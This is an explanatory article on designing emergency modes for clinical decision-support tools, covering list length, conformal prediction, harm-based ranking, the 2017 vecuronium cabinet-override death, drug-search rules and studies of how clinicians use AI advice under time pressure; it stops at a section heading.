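| Candidates shown | Cases with the right cause on the list | Candidates shown in all | Share of candidates that are right | Time to check the whole list |
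|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770 | 1,000 | 77% | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 900 | 3,000 | 30% | 60 seconds |
| 10 | 970 | 10,000 | 9.7% | 200 seconds |

Going from three candidates to ten puts the right cause on the list in 70 more cases. It also adds 7,000 candidates across all cases, of which only 1 in 100 is right, and checking each full list takes 140 seconds longer.

The clinician may not need to check the whole list. If she works down it and stops when a check confirms the cause, the extra candidates add no time in the 900 cases where the cause is in the top three. In 70 cases she finds it after an average of about 80 more seconds, assuming that these causes fall evenly between fourth and tenth place. In the last 30 she spends another 140 seconds and finds nothing. The average over all cases is only about 10 extra seconds, provided she follows the order and can trust her checks. If she goes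 through the whole list before deciding, she spends the extra 140 seconds in every case.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users of such lists. An expert verifier always recognises the right answer if it is listed, so she would be right in 90% of the collapses with three candidates and 97% with ten. A random guesser would be right in 30% with three and 9.7% with ten. A clinician with no time for checks is closer to the guesser, unless the list shows which candidate is most likely. She can then choose it and be right 77% of the time, however long the list is.

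An emergency list should therefore make its order obvious and be no longer than the clinician has time to check. If the patient needs treatment within a minute and the clinician can make three checks in that time, the list should show three candidates and keep the rest behind a button.

### Ranking by probability or by harm

A list in order of probability can leave out a rare cause that kills quickly. The alternative is to rank causes by expected harm, which is each cause's probability multiplied by the harm of missing it. The following figures are invented, with harm on a scale from 0 to 10.

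| Possible cause | Probability | Harm if missed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple faint | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Dehydration | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 0.15 | 8 | 1.20 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.08 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Torn aorta | 0.06 | 10 | 0.60 |

If the list has room for three candidates, ranking by probability gives faint, dehydration and heart rhythm. That list has an 85% chance of containing the right cause, but the causes it omits carry an expected harm of 1.4. Ranking by harm gives heart rhythm, embolism and torn aorta. This reduces the expected harm of the omitted causes to 0.9, but it also reduces the chance that the list contains the right cause to 29%.

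A mixed list does almost as well on harm and much better on probability. If the tool shows the most likely cause and then the two with the highest expected harm, the list has a 73% chance of containing the right cause, and the causes it leaves out have a total expected harm of 1.0. The screen would have to label the two parts, because a clinician who mistakes a dangerous possibility for a likely one may treat the patient for it.

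The harm figure should also include only harm that a prompt diagnosis could prevent. A cause that nobody can treat in time shouldn't rank at the top, however deadly it is.

*Reducing Emergency Diagnostic Uncertainty with TRACE* (Samadian, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE-Dx, a tool that ranks diagnoses by expected harm. It finds the past emergency patients whose vital signs and main complaint most resemble the new patient's. It estimates the probability of each diagnosis from its frequency among those patients, multiplies that by an urgency score, and lists the five diagnoses with the highest results. In the paper's example, the list for a 54-year-old with chest pain, breathlessness and a fast pulse has pulmonary embolism at the top and anxiety at the bottom.

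The researchers tested the tool on 2,501 past visits to a Boston emergency department. Among the top 1,000 results, the predicted diagnoses scored 92.5% on one measure of text similarity to the recorded diagnoses and 93.3% on another. These scores measure how closely the wording matched, not how often the list contained the right diagnosis. Some recorded diagnoses were only complaints, such as abdominal pain (16% of visits) and chest pain (14%), and the tool had already received the patient's complaint as input.

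The urgency scores are another weak point, because software derived them from the wording of diagnosis names. Samadian and colleagues describe the scores as an approximate guide to severity. Their study also didn't compare the list with one ranked by probability alone, so it's unclear whether ranking by harm catches more of the dangerous cases. The argument for ranking by harm seems sound, but a hospital would have to test it with harm scores from its own clinicians.

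### Lists that grow with uncertainty

A fixed list of three candidates is too long when the tool is nearly certain and may be too short when it is not. Across the 1,000 collapses, the tool could show one candidate in the 500 cases where its confidence is at least 0.9 and three in the rest. It would then show 2,000 candidates instead of 3,000, and the right cause would still be on the list in at least 875 cases.

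Conformal prediction is a general method for varying the length of a list in this way. The designer chooses how often the list should contain the right answer and uses past cases to find the cut-off that achieves it. With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, the procedure is:

1. For each past case, take the probability that the tool gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the right answer surprised the tool.
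2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th from the bottom. Suppose it is 0.92.
3. For each new case, list every candidate with a score of 0.92 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.08.

If pulmonary embolism has a probability of 0.95, it appears alone. If its probability is 0.62 and the next causes have probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the list contains the first three causes. The method works because a new case of the same kind as the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of scores, so it has a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 90. This holds even if the tool's probabilities are inaccurate, although poor ones lead to long lists.

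In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of models that classify cancers, such lists contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the top answer was wrong. However, *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the lists for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts and found that the lists often included unlikely classes.

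Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the 90% is an average over many cases. It isn't the chance that one patient's list is right, and the method may do better than 90% on easy cases and much worse on hard ones. As with StratCP, the guarantee also requires past cases that resemble the new ones, and a hospital may have few past collapses.

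*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds on average for any number of past cases, it may encourage clinicians to rely on too few. With 19 past cases and a target of 95%, for example, the cut-off is the highest of the 19 scores. Averaged over many hospitals, the lists would contain the right answer 95% of the time, but the rate would be below 90% at about one hospital in seven.

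Showing that severe errors are rare takes even more data. To show with 95% confidence that they happen in fewer than 1% of cases, a hospital needs 299 relevant cases with none. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested lists designed to limit severe errors in three kinds of medical image. It could not support a 1% limit for any of them, because the datasets contained too few severe cases to do so even if the lists had made no errors.

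### Whether the lists help people decide

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared conformal lists with fixed lists of three. They recruited 450 people online for three tasks, such as naming the emotion in a written comment, and matched the lists so that both types contained the right answer about equally often. People with conformal lists were more accurate on all three tasks. They scored 59.1% on the emotion task, against 55.4% for people with fixed lists. Accuracy fell to 56.9% when the researchers repeated that task with conformal lists averaging 2.8 candidates instead of 2.5. Conformal lists didn't consistently make people faster, and the experiment set no time limit.

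However, the model's first answer on emotions was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better to accept it. They often couldn't tell which answer that was because the researchers had hidden the model's ranking. This seems a good reason to show the ranking in an emergency.

Long lists caused more trouble in an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), where 599 people labelled photographs using 1,000 possible labels. They scored 41% without help, 63% with the model's top answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with conformal lists, so most of the benefit came from the first candidate. On hard but undamaged photographs, people with conformal lists scored 74% when the lists averaged 8 candidates and 53% when they averaged about 51, although both groups of lists contained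 the right label 90% of the time. Photographs that produce long lists may also be harder for people, which could explain part of the drop. But when people answered wrongly with these lists, the right label was on the list 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also blurred or otherwise damaged some photographs, which is closer to the poor data of an emergency. On the hard ones with the longest conformal lists, the model's top ten contained the right label only 20% of the time. People who saw the top ten scored 30%, compared with 52% for people who had no help. The conformal lists grew to about 91 candidates and usually contained the right label, but people who used them scored 51%, no better than those without help. When a list has to be that long, it would be better to show nothing, or to say that the tool can't narrow the causes down.

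Some designs go further and let people choose only from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this on 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. They were more accurate when confined to the list than when they could also choose "Other". *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in a game about fighting wildfires, where players could choose only actions that an AI rated close to its best one. The 1,600 players did about 30% better with this restriction than on their own, and slightly better than the AI.

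However, confinement looks unsafe for diagnosis. With three candidates, it would force an error in 100 of the 1,000 collapses, and a real patient may have a cause that the tool doesn't include. Confinement may suit choices between a few known actions, such as where to send the next fire crew, if the commander can still choose an option outside the list.

Studies with doctors have given mixed results. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave 62 cardiologists simulated advice from a tool for reading heart tracings, as either single answers or lists. Lists improved accuracy, especially in complex cases (by about half a standard deviation) and among doctors with less than 10 years' experience (by about two-thirds of a standard deviation).

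Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found much less benefit. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. A ranked list of five diagnoses with short explanations raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over no advice, which could easily be chance. A single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 points. The advice differed in quality as well as format, since the reasoned diagnosis was right in 80% of cases and the first item on the list in 65%. A summary in the trade press, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, reports that the lists also made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Both formats were about 200 words long and take most of a minute to read, so they would need heavy cutting for use in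 a collapse.

### The vecuronium death

The override on a hospital medicine cabinet is a simple emergency mode, because it both widens the search and skips the pharmacist's review. In 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used it when there was no emergency, and a patient died. In *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that collects reports of drug errors, reconstructed the case from a federal inspection report.

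The patient was in hospital with bleeding in the brain and about to have a scan. She was anxious about the enclosed space, so her doctor ordered a small dose of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. A pharmacist verified the order within minutes. The radiology nurse wasn't comfortable giving the drug, and the patient's own nurse was covering for a colleague. So the job went to a third nurse, who was training a newcomer and on her way to another task.

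At the cabinet, this nurse opened the patient's profile and typed "VE". Nothing appeared, because the cabinet searched by generic name and the profile listed the drug as midazolam. She switched to override and typed "VE" again. She selected the first result, vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The cabinet displayed a warning in a red box that the drug should go with an order for immediate treatment, but the drawer opened anyway.

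The vial contained a powder, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. The nurse turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions and didn't read the name on the front. She also missed or misunderstood a warning on the vial that the drug was a paralysing agent. She gave the injection and left. A technician looked in on the patient by camera, but the picture wasn't sharp enough to show that her chest had stopped moving. After 25 to 30 minutes, a porter noticed that she was unresponsive. A team restarted her heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen, and she died after doctors withdrew life support.

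The override both widened the search and removed the protection of the pharmacist's review. The nurse needed neither change, because the right drug was already in the profile and she could have found it by typing "MI" or switching the search to brand names. The cabinet was evidently still matching generic names, so the wider search left the original fault in place and returned the wrong drug instead of no results.

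Also, the red-box warning concerned the urgency of the order rather than the danger that the drug would stop the patient's breathing. A warning that she must be on a ventilator would have been more likely to expose the mistake, although people overlook good warnings too.

### How many letters to type

After the death, ISMP asked manufacturers to require at least five letters of a drug's name in a cabinet search. Typing "VERSE" doesn't bring up vecuronium. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found seven more reports from 2019 to 2022 of staff who typed three letters or fewer and then gave or nearly gave the wrong drug. In one, a nurse took out ketorolac, a painkiller that can cause bleeding, instead of the anaesthetic ketamine, and the patient needed treatment for bleeding. Hospitals don't have to report most such errors, so the true number is probably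 much higher.

The two main manufacturers added the option, but hospitals have to configure it themselves, and some nurses oppose it. Michelle Lehner, a nurse near Atlanta, told KFF Health News that she had lost almost 20 minutes looking for the anti-inflammatory drug Solu-Medrol because she had left out the hyphen. She would prefer to isolate dangerous drugs such as vecuronium and leave the search unchanged for other drugs. Emergency and operating rooms urgently need tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot, but so many nurses at Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals, misspelled it that managers put up reminders of the spelling. The chain still kept the rule because its chief executive thought that overstretched nurses were more likely to make mistakes.

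Before requiring five letters instead of one in drug searches, a children's hospital in Dallas measured the delay this would cause. American Nurse reports that in simulated withdrawals, nurses took 11 seconds on average, and 65% needed no help with spelling. The rest tended to ask a colleague instead of using the printed list. The hospital added common synonyms to the search and exempted anaesthesia carts, which hold few drugs and open only to specialists. The danger is the rare search that takes minutes, which a reassuring average can hide. The published account gives no error rates from before and after the change. ISMP's *Challenges with requiring five characters during ADC drug searches via override* (2021) advises hospitals to work out how such a rule could fail before they adopt it.

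Five letters are also too few for some names. In *Using name overlap analysis to understand medication name search safety*, Flynn, Mieure and Myers (2024) generated 20,020 random lists from 2,249 drug names and counted the letters needed to single out a drug. The number ranged from 3 to 29. Hydroxychloroquine and hydroxyzine, for example, share their first seven letters. Among high-alert drugs, which cause the most harm when mixed up, the longest overlap on a list was most often six letters.

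ISMP's *Call to Action* cites these results and supports the five-letter rule only as an interim measure. It asks manufacturers for a search that responds to each letter, so that the user keeps typing until only one name matches. This would separate drugs with similar names, but it might not have prevented the 2017 death, because two letters would have been enough to single out vecuronium if no other generic name in the cabinet began with "VE". A safer rule would require at least five letters, and more if needed to leave only one name.

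Such a rule makes spelling even more important, so users need another way to find the most urgent drugs. ISMP suggests pinning these drugs to the top of the screen, where a nurse can select tranexamic acid, for example, without typing. The pinned list has to stay short for the same reason a list of diagnoses does.

For dangerous drugs, ISMP also recommends that the cabinet require nurses to give a reason for taking the drug. For vecuronium, a nurse would have to select a purpose, with no "other" option, and confirm that the patient is or will be on a ventilator. A nurse who wanted to calm a patient before a scan would find no purpose that fitted, while a team about to put a patient on a ventilator could answer in a few seconds. However, according to ISMP's account of the death, a cabinet may not be able to withhold the drug when the answer is wrong.

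## How people use doubtful advice when time is short

The threshold calculation applied Chow's rule on the assumptions that clinicians adopt whatever the tool shows and that an empty panel leaves them exactly as accurate as they would be with no tool. Experiments contradict both assumptions, although few of them tested experts under real time pressure.

A designer can build her behaviour into the rule. Let r be the probability that she decides correctly when the tool shows a right answer, w the probability that she decides correctly when it shows a wrong one, and h the probability that she decides correctly when it shows nothing. If all errors do equal harm and delay does none, an answer with confidence p makes her more accurate when

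pr + (1 − p)w > h,

which rearranges to

p > (h − w)/(r − w).

If she copies everything, r is 1, w is 0 and the threshold is h, as before. Suppose instead that she is right 70% of the time with an empty panel (h), 85% with a right answer in front of her (r) and 60% with a wrong one (w). The threshold is then 0.4. If haste makes her less critical, so that r rises to 95% and w falls to 30%, the threshold rises to 0.62. If haste also makes her worse on her own, so that h falls to 50%, the threshold drops to 0.31. Time pressure can therefore move the best threshold in either direction, and a hospital has to measure all three probabilities to know which.

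### When the tool withholds its answer

The value of h should come from clinicians who know that a tool has abstained, because they may not behave like clinicians who have no tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. The study used descriptions of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none of them. The clinicians judged how likely each cause was and chose treatments.

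A model had made one prediction per cause for each patient, 135 in all. The researchers picked out 28 on which it did very badly, with an average accuracy of 10%. On the other 107 its accuracy was 91%. Each clinician worked through three cases without the model and then six with it. A random draw put 125 of them in a group that saw every prediction. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the bad ones. The results for the 28 bad predictions were:

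| | No model | Bad predictions shown | Model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Absent conditions wrongly diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

The fall in accuracy from 66% to 56% is an example of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. Hiding the bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. They missed treatments 35% more often than without the model, a statistically significant rise. Missed diagnoses rose by 18%, from 39% to 46%, but this rise could be due to chance.

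Clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm, before continuing, that a deferral expressed no opinion about the condition. Some may still have read it as a hint that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diagnoses left on the screen came to mind more easily than the hidden ones, or that deferral made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower, less reliable reasoning. The study can't separate these explanations. Whichever is right, a shift towards treating too little is bad for a collapsed patient, who may have only minutes in which treatment can work.

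Clinicians in the study had no time pressure and could stop and come back later. The cases without the model always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference from that baseline. The bigger problem for an emergency mode is that the researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to hide. A confidence threshold is much less selective. In the 1,000 collapses, a threshold of 0.9 hides 500 answers, 295 of them correct.

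The results give a rough estimate of how often advice must be right to avoid doing harm. Predictions that were right 10% of the time lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, and predictions that were right 91% of the time raised it by 5, from 80% to 85%. A straight line between those two results puts the break-even point at about 64%. If deferral itself lowers accuracy by two points, as it seemed to here, the break-even point falls to about 53%. The straight line is a guess and the two sets of cases differed in difficulty, but both estimates are far below 0.9.

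The effect of bad advice may also depend on who reads it. When the bad predictions were on the screen, the accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners fell from 72% to 51%, and that of physicians fell from 65% to 59%. The study was too small to test this difference. If it is real, a threshold that suits senior doctors could be too low for the staff most likely to be alone with a patient at night.

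### Which answer comes first

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of a countdown directly. The researchers asked 316 people online to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. With half marks for second-best medicines, the AI alone would score 70%. Some participants had a countdown showing a recommended 60 seconds per alien, and others had no timer.

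| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Poor suggestions matched, no timer | Poor suggestions matched, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

With the timer running, people who saw the advice first gave the same answer as the AI on 59% of the occasions when it was wrong or second-best, compared with 41% without it. Yet their lead over people without advice also grew, from 11 points to 23, because the timer lowered the scores of unaided people most. More copying is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a tool does harm in an emergency.

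In a separate experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without the timer. Copying rose only slightly with the timer, from 51% to 56%, and the rise could be chance. People who had worked with the timer tended to keep their hurried habits after it was removed, which probably made its effect harder to detect.

Time pressure had a similar effect in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), by Rastogi and colleagues. They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, then showed them predictions from an AI that they were told was 85% accurate. The researchers had reversed some of the AI's correct predictions. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the trend only just excluded zero.

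Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, seem to have found the opposite. Their participants followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. The results probably differ because of the order of events. Rastogi's participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, while Cao's committed to an answer before seeing the advice. In both experiments, people short of time stayed close to whichever answer came first, an effect known as anchoring.

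The alien experiment doesn't fit this account perfectly. People who answered first and then saw the advice matched slightly more poor suggestions under the timer, whereas Cao's result implies they would match fewer. But the timer also ran while they formed their own answers, and a hasty first answer may be easy to abandon. Cao and colleagues found that cutting the time before the first answer had effects that varied by task. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also found that time limits and incentives improved people's use of advice with some kinds of explanation and worsened it with others.

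Asking the clinician for her own diagnosis first should therefore protect her from the tool's errors, but it should also make the tool's correct answers less useful when she is rushed. In the alien experiment, answering first also took people 14 seconds longer under the timer, with no clear gain in accuracy. If the tool's answer then matches her own mistake, she may become more confident in it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of AI in pathology, calls this false confirmation. Showing the advice first seems the better default for an emergency mode if the tool is at least as accurate as its users on the cases in question.

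That default won't suit everyone. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they copied poor suggestions. On hard, timed puzzles, the frequent copiers scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way. How often people copied was stable during the session, though personality questionnaires hardly predicted it.

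In the experiment, people without a timer copied poor advice more when it appeared on only some of the puzzles than when it appeared on all of them. This difference disappeared under the timer, perhaps because people were already copying so much. A tool that usually abstains also gives advice only some of the time, so people may rely too much on its rare answers.

### Recommendations that come too late

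Trauma clinicians, unlike people solving puzzles, have professional judgement to fall back on. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni and colleagues worked with 35 of them from six hospital systems. Each clinician heard 12 spoken reports on injured children, based on real and mostly difficult cases, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports lasted 91 seconds on average, and the clinician then had 30 more seconds to decide.

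In three cases the clinicians had no support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the report mentioned them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a recommendation on each decision when the report ended. The researchers simulated the system so that 75% of its recommendations were correct.

When clinicians saw both the findings and the recommendations, their odds of making a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the findings alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), so the findings may have helped a good deal or done slight harm. The difference between the two kinds of support could also be due to chance. Neither kind slowed clinicians down.

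It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the recommendations themselves. Many clinicians settled on their final answers before the report ended, when no recommendation had yet appeared. Those answers were right 64% of the time in the cases that would later show a recommendation and 55% of the time in the cases that would not, although the two displays worked identically up to that point. The recommendations can't have caused that gap directly. It may be due to chance, or clinicians may have listened more carefully because they expected the system to check them. Clinicians also did about as well on decisions with a wrong recommendation as on decisions with a right one.

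Most of the advice came too late to change anything. The clinicians made 306 decisions for which the system had a correct recommendation. In 103 of them, they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In another 66, they had already chosen the wrong answer when it appeared, and they corrected only 15 of these. Late advice also did little harm. In 102 decisions with an incorrect recommendation, clinicians switched to a wrong answer only twice.

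Earlier advice would come in time for more decisions but would be based on less information about the patient. Suppose early advice is right 60% of the time and staff always follow it. Late advice is right 80% of the time but affects only a share u of decisions, and staff are right half the time on the rest. With late advice, the share of right decisions is 0.8u + 0.5(1 − u), which exceeds 0.6 only if u is more than a third. In the trauma experiment, participants who received a correct recommendation changed fewer than a quarter of their wrong answers.

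Early advice also gives staff time to prepare, for instance by sending for blood. If it is wrong, however, staff may hold on to it when later evidence points elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is to show early advice about steps that use few resources and are easy to undo, and to wait for more data before recommending anything that commits the team. The early advice needs to arrive before the clinicians typically form their own initial answers. About half of those answers came after they had heard the ambulance report and the first vital signs, but before the examination findings.

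### A tool in a simulated operating-room crisis

Emergencies usually involve a team, and a screen can change how its members work together. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) put 14 anaesthetic teams, each with one doctor and one nurse, through a realistic simulation in which the patient developed malignant hyperthermia, a rare and deadly reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs. Each team had to stop the gas that triggered the reaction and order the antidote, dantrolene.

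Seven teams had a support tool called Cassandra, which a researcher partly operated from another room. When a team entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen showed the typical symptoms, marked the ones the patient had and listed the six most likely alternatives.

The tool didn't speed up the diagnosis. Teams took 545 seconds on average to order the antidote with it and 519 without it. With only seven teams in each group, the true effect could range from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Nurses with the tool reported a lower workload (7.7 against 10.7 on a standard scale). They could follow the doctor's reasoning on the screen and contribute to it, whereas nurses in the other teams often had to listen to one side of a phone call to a senior doctor.

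Teams with Cassandra also checked more thoroughly. All of them ordered a blood gas test, which some of the other teams skipped, and they discussed more alternatives. But they were slower to take simple protective steps. Teams without the tool often guessed the diagnosis early and turned off the gas at once, which was the right thing to do. The tool seems to have led teams to focus more on confirming the diagnosis and less on treating the patient in the meantime.

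This observation came from video analysis of a handful of teams in one scenario, and an early guess would have looked much worse if it had been wrong. It still suggests that a list of possible causes should come with a safe first action. An example is "Could be malignant hyperthermia: stop the gas now." Stopping the gas does little harm if the guess is wrong, since the team can keep the patient asleep with another drug.

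### False alarms and silence

Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing or turning to other work when none does. A lower alarm threshold affects the two differently, because false alarms mainly erode compliance while missed events mainly erode reliance. The studies of AI advice use "overreliance" for copying wrong answers, which alarm researchers would call too much compliance.

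The students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues relied too much on the software. They missed more dangerous prescriptions when it gave no warning than when they had no software. The Copenhagen dispatchers may have acted on too few of the cardiac-arrest alerts, most of which were false.

Compliance and reliance aren't fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students monitor a simulated system while doing a tracking task. Misses by the automation seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

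Lowering the threshold mixes weak answers with strong ones. If they all look alike, staff who see mistakes in the weak answers may start to doubt the strong ones too, even after the emergency mode is off. Chow's rule leaves out this cost because it treats each answer separately.

A graded alarm avoids this by indicating how likely the event is. This helps because of how people respond to unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine in ten people respond at roughly the rate at which alarms are true. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and they all sound the same, people who match that rate respond to 25 of them, more or less at random, and catch about 6 real events.

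Now suppose the system can sort the same alarms into 20 "likely" ones, of which 16 are true, and 80 "possible" ones, of which 9 are true. If people respond to 16 of the likely alarms and 9 of the possible ones, they do the same amount of work but catch about 14 real events instead of 6. The drawback is that people can treat the "possible" label as permission to ignore an alarm. They catch only about 1 of the 9 real events in that group, compared with about 2 when all alarms sounded the same.

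Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with ordinary ones while people did a second task. People trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more and performed better on both tasks. They did best when they could also check an alarm against the underlying data. These were laboratory tasks, and a check is useful in a collapse only if it takes seconds.

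### Presenting a low-confidence answer

Hiding a doubtful answer protects people from advice that is usually wrong, so it makes sense below the break-even point that a hospital finds for its own staff. But clinicians may take an empty panel as reassurance. A panel that reads "No reliable answer: blood results missing. Embolism not ruled out" should reduce that risk, although Jabbour's deferral message was also explicit and missed treatments still rose.

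The opposite choice is to show the answer plainly, like any other. This is quick to read, and the alien experiment suggests that hurried people can gain a lot from advice that is right only 70% of the time. It suits a tool whose weakest displayed answers are still better than its users' own. But most emergency modes will show answers that vary widely in quality, and with a plain display the clinician cannot tell a 62% lead from a 95% one.

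Showing evidence without a recommendation leaves the judgement to the clinician. The tool might list the fast pulse, the low oxygen and the recent surgery without naming embolism. This is attractive when the tool is good at finding facts but poor at weighing them. However, the trauma experiment didn't establish that it improves decisions, and a list of evidence takes longer to read than a single diagnosis. A summary can also mislead, because what it highlights and leaves out influences people's judgement. The trauma clinicians worried much less about errors in the summary than in the recommendations, and several regarded the summary as objective. Mastrianni and colleagues propose that such displays also show which information is missing, how long it would take to get and how likely it is to change the decision. In a collapse, that could help the clinician decide whether to wait for a blood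 result.

The remaining option is to show the answer with a label. In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds otherwise. When a low-confidence prediction was wrong, people who had the extra time and saw the confidence labeled "low" were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who had the extra time but no label. People who never saw the AI's prediction were right on 61.8% of the same cases, so the label reduced anchoring on the prediction but did not remove it. The experiment had no group with a label and no extra time, which is the combination an emergency mode would usually have to offer.

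A label still seems the best default for answers above the break-even point, because it keeps clinicians from mistaking weak answers for strong ones and takes almost no time to read. It should give the success rate the hospital has measured for similar answers, since raw scores can be badly off, as they were in the program Bao and colleagues tested. For the patient on the ward, the panel might read "Possible pulmonary embolism. Right in about 6 of 10 similar cases. Fetch ultrasound." The clinician sees the suggestion before she has settled on another cause, along with a reason to doubt it and a quick way to check it.

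## Switching the mode on, limiting it and ending it

The clinician sees the labelled 62% lead only if the emergency mode is already on. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance who or what may start the mode, which checks it suspends, how long it lasts, who is told about it and what is logged.

### Who or what starts the mode

A start rule can fail by turning the mode on when there is no emergency, or by not turning it on in time. The 1,000 collapses give a rough price for each failure. By the earlier cost table, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 0.65 per case to the penalty if silence costs 1, as it might for a stable patient. It saves 0.75 per case if silence costs 5, as it might in a real emergency. If q is the probability that the emergency is real, starting the mode is worthwhile when

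0.75q > 0.65(1 − q),

which gives q > 0.46. If silence in an emergency costs 10, the saving is 2.5 per case and the required probability falls to 0.21. These figures cover only the lower threshold. Suspending checks makes a needless start more harmful, so a mode that suspends many of them needs stronger evidence of an emergency.

The clinician can start the mode herself, the software can start it automatically, or the software can suggest it and wait for her to confirm. The clinician knows things no sensor measures, but she may be busy with chest compressions or not think to switch it on. Software reacts quickly but can mistake a loose sensor for a stopped heart. The following figures are invented and assume 1,000 uses of the tool, 100 of them in real emergencies.

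| Start | Emergencies without the mode | Needless starts | Added cost if silence in an emergency costs 5 | Added cost if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 30 | 9 | 28 | 81 |
| Automatic | 10 | 90 | 66 | 84 |
| Suggested, then confirmed | 15 | 20 | 24 | 51 |

The automatic rule handles 90% of the emergencies and 90% of the other cases correctly, but half of its starts are unnecessary because emergencies are rare. In the last row, the software suggests the mode in the same 180 cases. Clinicians accept 80 of the 90 correct suggestions and 15 of the 90 wrong ones. They also start the mode without a suggestion in five emergencies and five other cases.

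This makes suggestion look like the best default, but the result depends on people answering the prompt. If busy clinicians accepted only 60 of the 90 correct suggestions, the figure in the first column would rise from 24 to 39, and a manual button alone would do better. The prompt should therefore need only one press, from anyone at the bedside, and the manual button should stay available. A call for the resuscitation team is a good trigger for the suggestion, because somebody has already judged the patient to be in danger.

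Hospitals also need a rule for when staff may use the button. For overrides on medicine cabinets, Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Establishing and Managing an ADM Override Compliance System* allows them in a time-sensitive emergency when waiting for the pharmacist would significantly compromise the patient's condition. A busy shift doesn't meet that test, which depends on the harm the delay would cause. Asking a senior doctor for permission would use up the time the mode is meant to save. It seems better to authorise staff in certain roles in advance and review their use of the mode afterwards.

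If a system takes written requests, a claim of urgency in the text should not be enough to remove protections, because anyone can write such a claim, including the author of a document the system reads.

### Suspending some checks and keeping others

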